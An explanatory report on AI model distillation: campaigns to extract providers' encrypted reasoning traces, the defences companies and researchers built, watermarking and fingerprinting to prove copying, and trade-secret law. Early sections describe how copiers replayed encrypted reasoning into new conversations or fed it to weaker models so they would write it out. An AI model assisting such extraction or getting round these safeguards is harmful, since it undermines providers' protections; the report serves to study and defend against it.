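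The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI's service encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. This saves OpenAI from storing the reasoning, but it leaves customers with an encrypted copy that they are not supposed to be able to read.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a group of users who tried to obtain reasoning that OpenAI had encrypted. In one method, they copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out. They did not break the encryption or get into a database. The report dates the first activity to the first week of July. Requests peaked on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign completely by 28 July.

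OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but did not know whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Moonshot AI had denied in July that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation.

OpenAI also did not say how many of the attempts succeeded. The number was probably too small to matter much for training. Even if each of the 16,000 requests had yielded one complete trace, the traces would have equaled 2% of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. But the method could have become much more productive if nobody had stopped it.

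Independent researchers found related flaws at about the same time. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August and described by Tom's Hardware, covers their tests of services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. After the researchers reported this to the companies, the same attacks stopped working. In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI also replayed Claude's encrypted reasoning in new conversations to recover it.

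Both companies have since restricted where encrypted reasoning can be used. Starting with GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, a reasoning trace works only with the conversation that produced it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. OpenAI's older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the new models' traces, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

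Anthropic has taken similar steps. API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of an earlier conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older Claude models can't read the newer models' reasoning, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning trace. Some honest developers had to adapt their software to these rules. Programs often edit long conversations to save money, for example by removing old messages, which may now cause them to lose the model's reasoning.

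### How well the new protections work

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, and uses separate classifiers to check requests and answers for attempts to extract it. To test these defences, it had six attacking models try to recover the reasoning, adapting as they went. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports the average success rate of attacks on reasoning from an earlier request. OKDIARIO also gives the rate for reasoning from the current request.

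| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra, original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra, new protections |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Suppose a copier wanted as many traces as DeepSeek's 800,000, and each attempt had the same chance of success as in the test. Using the easier method each time, the copier would have needed about 1.5 million attempts against the old model, compared with about 89 million against the new one. Anthropic accused Alibaba of making over 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months, so 89 million attempts could be feasible in volume alone. But the copier would find it hard to make that many obvious extraction attempts without losing the accounts.

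OpenAI made these measurements itself, and its attackers could try only the methods they found. The outside researchers' success against three companies suggests that a developer's own tests can miss a serious flaw.

In June, the US think tank CNAS (2026) judged the existing defences against distillation insufficient. Anthropic published its most favourable results in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), which cites early evidence that new methods had reduced the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens they extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic measured this on its own service, and KultureGeek points out that nobody has audited the figure independently. The copiers may also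 have moved to other providers instead of giving up.

Besides restricting the use of old reasoning, Anthropic uses two classifiers to detect extraction attempts. Its own staff and outsiders tried to evade the classifiers, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It also caps the usage of persistent offenders and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, which hardly affects someone who is blocked once but makes thousands of attempts expensive.

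Anthropic says the filters wrongly flag less than 0.1% of honest requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a large service that receives 100 million honest requests a day would still wrongly block 100,000 of them. A company whose automated coding tools send 10,000 requests a day would have ten blocked, and might have to pay for them.

A filter for reasoning extraction will wrongly flag some users more often than others. Someone who asks for a recipe has almost no chance of setting it off. A teacher who wants every step of a proof is more likely to, and so is a programmer investigating why a model made a mistake.

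If the filters discourage copiers, a growing share of the requests they block will come from honest users. Suppose copiers make a million attempts a day, and the filters catch 90% of them but also block 100,000 legitimate requests by mistake. One blocked request in ten is then legitimate. If most copiers give up and only 50,000 attempts a day remain, the filters catch 45,000 of them and still block 100,000 legitimate requests, so more than two thirds of the blocked requests are legitimate. The company would then have a reason to loosen the filters, which would give copiers a reason to come back.

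Anthropic also gives up income when it bans these accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. At $25 per million tokens, the price used earlier, each trillion would be worth $25 million, although much of the traffic was probably input, which costs less. A smaller company might find it harder to turn that money down.

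### Altering the answers

The agencies' second recommendation, to change the responses that suspected copiers receive, is the most contentious of the three. The agencies don't specify the changes. A provider could leave out some of the explanation, which would do little harm, or insert mistakes.

Altered answers would be a serious problem for anyone the provider wrongly suspects. People notice when a service blocks them, and they can complain or go elsewhere. They may not notice a subtly wrong answer, and could put faulty code into a product or act on bad medical advice. If the provider wrongly altered responses at the error rate Anthropic reports for its filters, up to 100,000 honest requests a day would receive worse answers in the example above. Copiers are also better prepared than ordinary customers to notice altered answers. The agencies say that Chinese developers check response quality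 to detect such countermeasures.

Researchers have therefore looked for changes that spoil an answer as training data but leave it useful to read. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed *antidistillation sampling*, which exploits the fact that a language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student. For each possible next token $t$, it estimates how much worse the stand-in would perform after training on that token. In simplified form, it then chooses the token with probability

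$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\, e^{\lambda d(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's original probability for the token, $d(t)$ is the estimated damage to the student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes.

Suppose that the model is about to write the next token of a calculation and has three options:

| Next token | Original probability | Damage $d$ | Probability at $\lambda = 1$ | Probability at $\lambda = 2$ |
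|---|---|---|---|---|
| "therefore" | 50% | 0 | 27% | 12% |
| "so" | 45% | 1 | 66% | 79% |
| a wrong number | 5% | 1 | 7% | 9% |

Most of the changes replace a word with another that means the same to a reader. But the method also makes wrong numbers more likely, and the risk grows as the provider strengthens the defence. The method also assumes that whatever harms the stand-in model will harm the real student, which may be very different.

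Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, instead had a language model rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning. The rewritten trace had to remain coherent and lead to the right answer, but be poor training material. They tried several methods, including some that use gradients to calculate the changes. A simple written instruction to the rewriting model strongly hindered students' learning without making the teacher's own results worse. The same technique could also put a watermark into the student.

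This result suggests that a provider could show customers some reasoning without giving copiers much to learn from. But a reader who wants to know how the model reached its answer would see a deliberately altered trace.

There is a more general reason to expect a trade-off. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, point out that whatever makes an answer useful can also make it easier to imitate. They treat the problem as a game between the provider and a copier who adapts. In outline, the provider wants to find

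$$\min_{q\,:\,U(q) \ge u}\ \max_{s}\ A(s, q)$$

where $q$ is a way of answering, $U(q)$ its usefulness to customers and $u$ the least that customers will accept. The ability of the copier's student, $A$, depends on both $q$ and the copier's training method $s$. The provider has to assume that the copier will choose the best method for whatever defence it meets, for example by giving more weight to the most valuable answers. A defence that works only against one fixed training method may fail as soon as the copier changes it.

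### What independent tests found

Jiang tested nine versions of such defences under the same conditions. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model from the same family. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 on general tasks. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers, trained a new copy of the student on the altered answers, and compared it with a copy trained on the unaltered ones.

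Three versions paraphrased the answers more or less freely. Another three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The remaining three shortened them, either by cutting them off at 512 or 1,024 tokens or by removing the working and leaving only the result. To measure the protection, Jiang used the ratio

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{score of the student trained on defended answers}}{\text{score of the student trained on ordinary answers}}$$

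on each of three tests. A ratio of 1 means that the defence achieved nothing. Of the 27 ratios, 26 lay between 0.93 and 1.03.

Removing the working was the exception, reducing the student's score on competition mathematics from 67.8% to 31.4%. It had no such effect on programming, where the finished code already contains most of what a student needs. Even the freest paraphrasing left the mathematics score at 69.4%, slightly above the score without any defence, though the difference is only eight of the 500 problems and may well be chance.

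Wrong answers mostly affected the student model's conversation ability. When 30% of the answers it was trained on were wrong, its score on a conversation test fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, while its programming score rose slightly. A provider that did this to everyone would have to give honest customers wrong answers 30% of the time to lower the copy's conversation score by 7%.

The ratio is a poor measure of what a copier gains because it ignores how good the student was beforehand, so the poor results for these defences are weaker evidence against them than they appear. Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable. Suppose such a student scores 65% before it sees the teacher's answers and 68% afterwards. A defence that wiped out the entire gain would still have a ratio of 0.96 and would appear to have failed. The low mathematics score has the opposite problem of making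 a defence look too effective. Training on bare results may have taught a capable student to stop working things out, in which case a copier who noticed could go back to the original student.

Jiang's teacher model also ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so the defence removed the worked solution from the answer itself. People who ask for help with mathematics usually want that solution. OpenAI and Anthropic hide a separate reasoning trace and still let the model explain its answer, so customers lose less but a student model has more to learn from. We therefore can't use Jiang's test to predict how well the companies' approach works.

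The paraphrasing result seems to conflict with the strong effect Ma and colleagues got from rewriting, probably because the two methods had different aims. Jiang's paraphrasing model had to keep the answer correct and change only its wording and structure, and a student model can learn mathematics from a solution in any wording. Ma and colleagues told their model to make the reasoning less useful for training.

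Both studies tested only the simplest copier, who asks each question once and trains on the answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) criticises this practice and cites Savani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and Jiang as examples. It proposes stating two limits for every test. The *query budget* is the number of requests the copier can send, and the *data budget* is the number of different prompts the copier has. The usual test leaves out a copier with 10,000 prompts and a budget of 50,000 queries, who can use the extra 40,000 where they help most.

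Whether a defence works can also depend on the interface. Some providers let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, which gives them more control over the rest, so the paper compares services with and without this feature. Jiang points out that a stronger copier can only do better than the simple one, so a defence that fails the simple test doesn't work, but passing is only weak evidence that it does.

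### Less data or weaker copies

Anthropic counts the tokens that copiers extract, OpenAI counts successful attacks, and academic researchers mostly measure the student's ability. A defence can do very well by the first two measures and poorly by the third. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that a student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Ability doesn't have to rise in proportion to either, and a student probably learns much more from the first few billion tokens than from the last few.

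Lambert's estimate that Moonshot AI and MiniMax might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens gives an idea of the size of the problem. Anthropic's reduction applies to reasoning, while his estimate covers everything in the exchanges, but the same percentages would have the following effect:

| Reduction | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| None | 150–400 billion |
| 90% | 15–40 billion |
| 99% | 1.5–4 billion |

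A copier who lost 90% of the data could still have roughly enough for a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's, which has about 20 billion tokens. Even after a 99% reduction, the remainder could approach the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to turn ordinary open models into good reasoners. The difference between 90% and 99% matters a great deal, and Anthropic's estimate covers that whole range. A copier who collects data for one subject, such as programming, also needs less of it.

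OpenAI tested how much a student model learns from a teacher's hidden reasoning. It trained two copies of the same pre-trained model on the teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the exact reasoning traces, and the other from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see.

After fine-tuning, the version with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, but the advantage mostly disappeared after OpenAI trained both versions further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO, the version with the exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget OpenAI tested for answering, and the other version did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says only that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets,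 which makes the result sound more favourable to hiding the reasoning.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous abilities, which is reasonable if those abilities appear mainly when a model can think for a long time. But the study also suggests that a copier with enough computing power can make up for much of what a summary leaves out, which fits Beren's and Lambert's view that reinforcement learning is important. A copier that can't do much reinforcement learning would lose more by seeing only the summary.

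These measurements don't include what copiers do when a provider shuts them out. They can pay experts for similar work or train on the full reasoning of models with public weights, whose use nobody can limit or monitor. The copier's loss is then the difference in training value between Claude's reasoning and the best substitute. That difference may be small, since Lambert has found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

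## How can an owner show that a model or dataset was copied?

An owner can often show that a suspect model was made from the owner's weights, even after someone has fine-tuned them. It is much harder to show that a model was trained on the owner's data or on answers from the owner's model, unless the owner marked the data or answers before the copying began.

Suppose a rival clinic starts selling a fracture detector that behaves suspiciously like the hospital's. The clinic may have copied the hospital's weights, trained its own model on the outputs of the hospital's model, or trained it on stolen X-rays. It may also have done nothing wrong, since two good detectors agree on most images. The hospital needs a separate test for each accusation, and each test must look for a result that an honestly built model would almost never produce.

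Anthropic and OpenAI relied mainly on account records when they accused Chinese developers of distillation. An owner without such records needs evidence from the suspect model itself. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, lists watermarks among the reactive defences, which reveal a theft but don't prevent it.

### Copied weights

If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can compare them with their own. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two independently trained models have very different weights, while fine-tuning leaves many of a model's weights nearly unchanged. A *fingerprint* is a feature that a model already has and passes on to its descendants. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a way to check a model's ancestry from a sample of its weights and work out which models someone merged to make it.

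The owner can usually only query the suspect model, and so has to judge by its answers. General similarity is poor evidence of copying. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

The owner can instead plant a secret trigger by training the model to give a particular answer to an input that nobody else would send. The hospital could draw a small white cross in the corner of 20 X-rays, flip a coin for each to choose "fracture" or "no fracture", and train its model to give those answers. An unrelated model would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 coin flips.

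A thief can weaken a trigger by fine-tuning the model, or by *merging* it with another model of the same architecture. In the simplest form of merging, the thief takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{stolen}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{other}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share that comes from the stolen model. This requires no further training.

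Recent tests give conflicting results on how well triggers survive fine-tuning and merging. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased one type of trigger, Chain&Hash, and made another, instructional fingerprinting, unreliable. Merging rapidly erased both. But in *DNF* (2026), instructional fingerprinting still worked every time after fine-tuning and survived merging fairly well, apparently because its triggers use rare tokens. The amount of fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. *DNF* used 5,000 examples from each of two datasets, while *KinGuard* used up to 52,000 examples and went through them twice.

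Each of these papers also reports good results for its own new method, so independent tests would be more convincing. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a model unlearn certain facts, so that the gaps in its knowledge identify it. The gaps resist merging, but the paper acknowledges that further fine-tuning gradually fills them in. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports that its fingerprint survived merging in any proportion, while an older one, TRAP, became useless. However, the researchers merged the model with a fine-tuned version of itself, which is an easier test than merging it with a less closely related model.

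### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that needs no trigger. Developers normally shuffle their training text, and a model memorizes texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The random order therefore leaves a faint trace in the weights that an independently trained model would not have.

To look for the trace, the owner measures how probable the suspect model finds each of $n$ training texts. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the owner corrects for this with an unrelated model. The owner then calculates the rank correlation $\rho$ between these results and the order of training, and converts it into

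$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.01$, typical of the correlations the researchers found. With 10,000 texts, $t$ is about 1, and an independent model would reach that 16% of the time. With a million texts, $t$ is about 10, which an independent model would practically never reach.

The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, including some made by averaging several models. In all but six cases, the *p-value*, the probability that an independent model would produce so strong a result, was at most about one in 100 million. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text, so a thief who hid the trace this way would lose much of the model's usefulness. The test also suggested that a widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the dataset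 from the one stated in its documentation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The test also works if the suspect service returns only text, but it takes more effort. A bigger obstacle is that outsiders can't check the result unless the owner reveals some of the training data and its order. The researchers suggest revealing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

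The test shows only that the suspect model is not independent of the owner's training run. A student model trained on the original's answers is not independent either, although it would probably carry a much weaker trace of that run.

Sometimes the owner has only text that the suspect model wrote, such as social media posts. The owner can repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, and check whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. For an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.0014. In experiments with much smaller models, the method stopped working once the thief had fine-tuned the stolen model on 1% as many documents as the original training set contained.

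### Copied answers

An ordinary trigger rarely survives distillation. A copier who sends the hospital's model only normal X-rays never sees its answer to a white cross, so the student doesn't learn it. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed *entangled watermarks* to solve this problem for classifiers. They trained the model to process the trigger with the same internal features it uses for ordinary inputs. The hospital's model would recognise the cross partly through the features that detect fractures, and a student that learned those features would tend to respond to the cross as well. The drawback is that sharing features in this way may make the model slightly less accurate on ordinary X-rays.

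A thief can still remove an entangled watermark. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Lukas and colleagues as evidence that any existing model watermark can be removed without making the model much less useful.

The owner of a language model can put the watermark into the text itself. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often. Someone with the key can then count them. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are green, the result is

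$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

standard deviations above what chance would give. Text with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a $z$ of about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 times.

Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student trained on watermarked text can pick up a slight preference for green tokens. They called the text "radioactive" because it leaves a trace in models trained on it. If 51% of a student's tokens are green when 50% are expected, a sample of 200 tokens contains only two extra green tokens, which could easily be chance. In a million tokens, the same percentage gives a $z$ of 20, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The tester should count repeated phrases only once, or the result will look stronger than it is.

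Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, obtained less encouraging results. They trained students in several ways on 1,000 answers from an open model with 72 billion weights, and none of the three kinds of watermark they tested in the answers left a consistent trace in the students. With the watermark that Sander and colleagues studied, students trained on watermarked answers sometimes had a weaker signal than students trained on ordinary ones. DuFFin, a separate test that compares models' answers to diagnostic questions, could not reliably distinguish students from unrelated models.

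But a thousand answers is very few compared with the smallest campaign that Anthropic described in February, which involved over 150,000 exchanges. That many would give a watermark a far better chance of being detected, though a company would probably mix the answers with a lot of other data, which would dilute the watermark.

A copier can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried paraphrasing them with software and translating them into French and back. Both weakened the trace from the watermark that Sander and colleagues had studied, but they also affected the student:

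| Answers used for training | Average accuracy | Similarity to the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Watermarked, then paraphrased | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Watermarked, then translated and back | 48.62% | 0.088 |

Paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy by only two percentage points. A copier who wants a capable model, and doesn't mind if it sounds different from the original, might accept that loss.

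### Claude's watermark

Large developers have begun to watermark their models' text for another reason. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* reports that the method is based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model normally chooses at random among the likely next words, and the watermark uses a secret key to influence that choice. The watermark applies to texts of more than 200 tokens.

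In principle, Anthropic could look for this watermark in a competitor's model, but it would have to show that the watermark carries over from Claude's text to a student model trained on it. Android Authority quotes the company as saying that detection works poorly on short samples and that the watermark is weaker in factual passages because there are fewer words to choose from. Program code and mathematics, which copiers particularly want, may have the same problem. According to *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated* (Montti, 2026), Anthropic also says that light editing probably leaves the watermark in place, while a complete rewrite removes it.

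Outsiders would have trouble checking an accusation of copying that relies on a watermark. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, reported in November that most people still had no way to test for Claude's watermark, because developers keep their keys and detectors private. Anthropic has said it is working on a public detection service.

A positive result could also have an innocent explanation. People post Claude's answers all over the web, so a developer might train on them without ever opening a Claude account.

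### Why membership inference does not prove use of data

An owner who suspects that someone trained a model on their records might try membership inference, which typically looks for records that the model predicts unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is not sound evidence. To convince a judge, the owner would need to know the false-positive rate, meaning how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer had used the record. Measuring it would require retraining the suspect model many times without the record. The owner doesn't know what else is in the training set and usually could not afford the computing.

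Researchers have tried to estimate the rate by testing records that the model cannot have seen, but Zhang and colleagues find problems with each version of this idea:

- With articles published after the model's training, the test may only be telling old texts from new ones.
- Articles from just before and just after the end of training are more alike. But this only helps an owner whose articles date from those weeks, and the developer may have collected them from that website much earlier.
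- Unpublished drafts usually differ in quality from the final version. Publishing a text also affects what other people write.

To illustrate the last problem, the researchers imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have been trained on Wikipedia's text about him. Comparing the book with a version about Leo Osborne would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer had used the book.

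Membership inference also tends to flag records that were not in the training data but resemble it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) points out that an accused developer could discredit the test in court by showing how often it makes this mistake.

### False accusations from dataset inference

*Dataset inference*, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines weak evidence from many records. The hospital would add random noise to an X-ray until the suspect model's answer changed. This tends to take more noise for images in the model's training set. If it takes clearly more noise for the hospital's private X-rays than for public ones, the hospital would conclude that the model derives from its data, whether the clinic stole the X-rays, the weights or the answers. Maini and colleagues reported at least 95% confidence from as few as ten private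 records, though measuring 100 records can take 30,000 queries.

Szyller and colleagues proved that the method can accuse innocent developers whose data is of the same kind as the owner's but does not overlap with it. In a simplified case with a linear model, they put the probability of a false accusation at

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of records in the owner's training set, $k$ the number used in the test, $D$ the number of features in each record that are pure noise, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With $m$ = 50,000 and $D$ = 10, testing ten records gives a 49% chance of accusing an innocent developer. Testing 10,000 records reduces this only to 31%, and the owner has to reveal a fifth of the private dataset to do it.

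Szyller and colleagues found confident false accusations in experiments with neural networks as well as in the simplified case. *MOVE* (2022) describes tests on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, in which dataset inference flagged every independent model as stolen.

The method can also miss real thefts. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on a stolen dataset using adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The model escaped detection, but its accuracy was about 6 to 13 percentage points lower.

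### Planting records at random

Zhang and colleagues solve the problem of the false-positive rate by having the owner make a random choice before releasing the data. Suppose a medical publisher prepares two versions of each of 20 case reports, which differ only in an invented reference number. It flips a coin to decide which version of each report to publish and keeps the other secret. Later it finds that a suspect model gives a higher probability to the published version in 17 of the 20 pairs.

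If the published versions had no influence on the model, each pair would come out this way with a probability of one half, like another coin flip. The probability of 17 or more is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{1140+190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0013$$

By comparison, 14 or more would happen by chance 5.8% of the time, which is weak evidence. The publisher can calculate these odds without retraining anything, because it chose each version by a coin flip. The two versions don't have to be equally natural, because the coin was equally likely to pick either one for publication, whichever the model happens to favour.

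The calculation does depend on several assumptions:

- The publisher flipped a fair coin separately for each report. If one flip had decided all 20, a model with a general liking for one set of versions could match every time by luck.
- The other versions stayed secret, and nobody repeated the published reference numbers elsewhere. Otherwise the model could have learned them from another source.
- The publisher recorded its choices before the model's training, for example in a sealed list held by a third party, and settled in advance how it would run the test. A publisher that planted 100 pairs and reported the best 20 could make almost any model look guilty.
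- The publisher counts every model it tests. If it tests 100 innocent ones, there is a 12% chance that at least one will reach 17. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests.

A model that was not trained on the reports would have a 0.0013 chance of giving this result. The chance that the suspect model was not trained on them is a different number, because it also depends on the other evidence. The test cannot show how the developer got the reports. The developer might have bought them from a supplier without knowing where they came from.

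The owner needs fewer records if each one is chosen from more alternatives. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news company that adds a random nine-digit number to an article, perhaps in the web page's code, where only software will read it. If the model ranks the real number among the $k$ most likely of $N$ possible numbers, the false-positive rate is at most $k/N$. For a number in the top 1,000 of a billion, that is one in a million. But the test works only if the model has memorised the number, which is unlikely if the number appeared only once in training, and a developer who cleans the text may delete it.

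An owner of confidential data can plant records in its archive. If the owner gives each supplier a different random version of these records, it may also learn whose copy leaked.

### Marking a whole dataset

A planted record is easy to lose among millions of others, so researchers have also tried to mark the whole dataset. In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced *radioactive data*, a method for marking images. The owner shifts the images of each class very slightly in a secret random direction, and a classifier trained on them tends to learn weights that point in that direction.

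For text, *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method close to the publisher's test. The owner has a language model reword each document several times, each time with a different secret watermark, then publishes one version and keeps the others private. If the suspect model consistently predicts the published versions better than the private ones, it probably trained on them. The test uses the size of each difference as well as its direction, so it can work with fewer documents than a test that only counts how often the published version is predicted better.

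Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make smaller edits. They choose pairs of words at random and change the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The owner can then look for these pairs in text that the suspect model writes, without knowing the probabilities it assigns to words. In tests on four models and three datasets, the method detected fine-tuning on the marked data with a p-value below 0.01, and it still worked when less than 5% of the fine-tuning text was marked. This is useful for owners of expert data, which developers mostly use for fine-tuning.

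A good test must also avoid accusing developers who copied nothing. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) reports that its watermark produced no false accusations in tests on models that had not trained on the marked text. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) compares each model with another trained on the same data without the watermark, which shows whether the watermark itself causes the result. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) claims an AUC above 0.86 for planted text even after all of it has been paraphrased, but an AUC doesn't show how often a method would accuse an innocent developer.

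An owner who did not mark the data can still try to make the model reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues accept a reproduced passage as proof if it is long and distinctive, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. This works only for data that the model has memorised well.

### Dishonest accusers

Most of these tests assume that the accuser is honest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest accuser can make an independent model look stolen. The accuser searches for slightly altered inputs that cause many different models to make the same mistake, then presents them as its secret triggers. A rival's model makes the mistake too, so it appears to be a copy.

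Registering the triggers in advance doesn't prevent false claims of ownership. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a developer could register a fingerprint that matches models in general, wait for a competitor to release a model, and claim it as a copy. The competitor's model would be dated after the registration, as a real copy would be.

An independent examiner could run the same test on models known to be unrelated and reject any trigger that also works on them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe a trusted arbitrator for ownership disputes. The arbitrator should also make the random choices. If the hospital flipped the coins for its white crosses in private, it could first check what ordinary detectors output for those 20 X-rays and then claim that the coins had landed that way.

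## What does the law protect, and what does it require of the owner?

The law protects confidential datasets and weights well against people who break in or betray a confidence, but it protects a model much less well against someone who uses its answers to copy it. In that case, the owner relies mostly on its contract with the customer. An owner of personal data also has duties to the people the data describes, and may have to report a theft to a regulator.

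### Secret data and secret weights

The main US statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and the EU adopted its Trade Secrets Directive the same year. Both protect information that meets three conditions:

- it is secret, meaning that others in the field don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by lawful means;
- it has economic value because it is secret;
- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

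The hospital's labelled X-rays easily meet the first two conditions. A collection can be secret even when some of its parts are public, so a developer's selection of web pages may qualify. Weights kept on the owner's servers can qualify too, but published weights cannot.

The third condition makes security a legal requirement as well as a practical one. "Reasonable" measures do not have to stop a state intelligence agency. But many of the companies studied by Sun and colleagues shipped unencrypted models inside phone apps, and a company that does this would struggle to persuade a court that it had tried to keep its model secret. An owner who gives data to an annotation firm needs a confidentiality agreement for the same reason.

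A US court can order the thief to stop using the secret and to pay damages, which it can triple if the theft was wilful and malicious. Theft can also be a crime, as in Linwei Ding's case. Under the directive, courts can order the destruction of "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. A model trained on a stolen dataset might count as one. Under both laws, a buyer who knows or should know that data was stolen is also liable. After the publicity about the Mercor breach, anyone who bought those files would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the theft.

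### Is querying a model reverse engineering?

Neither law prohibits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. The US statute excludes it from "improper means", a term that covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The directive permits people to test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a contract forbids it.

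A customer who works out a bank's three weights from three honest queries therefore has a good defence. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names has a much weaker one, because misrepresentation is on the American list of improper means.

The closest US precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife had compiled a database of life-insurance premiums and let the public look up individual quotes on a website. Its competitors hired someone to query the site automatically and collected more than 43 million quotes. The trial judge reasoned that the quotes were public, so taking them could not be improper. In 2020, a federal appeals court disagreed. Compulife had let people look up as many quotes as they could by hand, but a program could collect enough to take the secret database itself. In 2024, the same court upheld the finding that the competitors had misappropriated a trade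 secret.

The precedent helps model owners because it treats the scale and method of the querying as relevant. But Compulife's quotes came directly from its database, so the competitors obtained part of the secret itself. A student model, however, has new weights that may look nothing like the teacher's. The student's owner could argue that it had acquired only answers, which the provider chose to sell.

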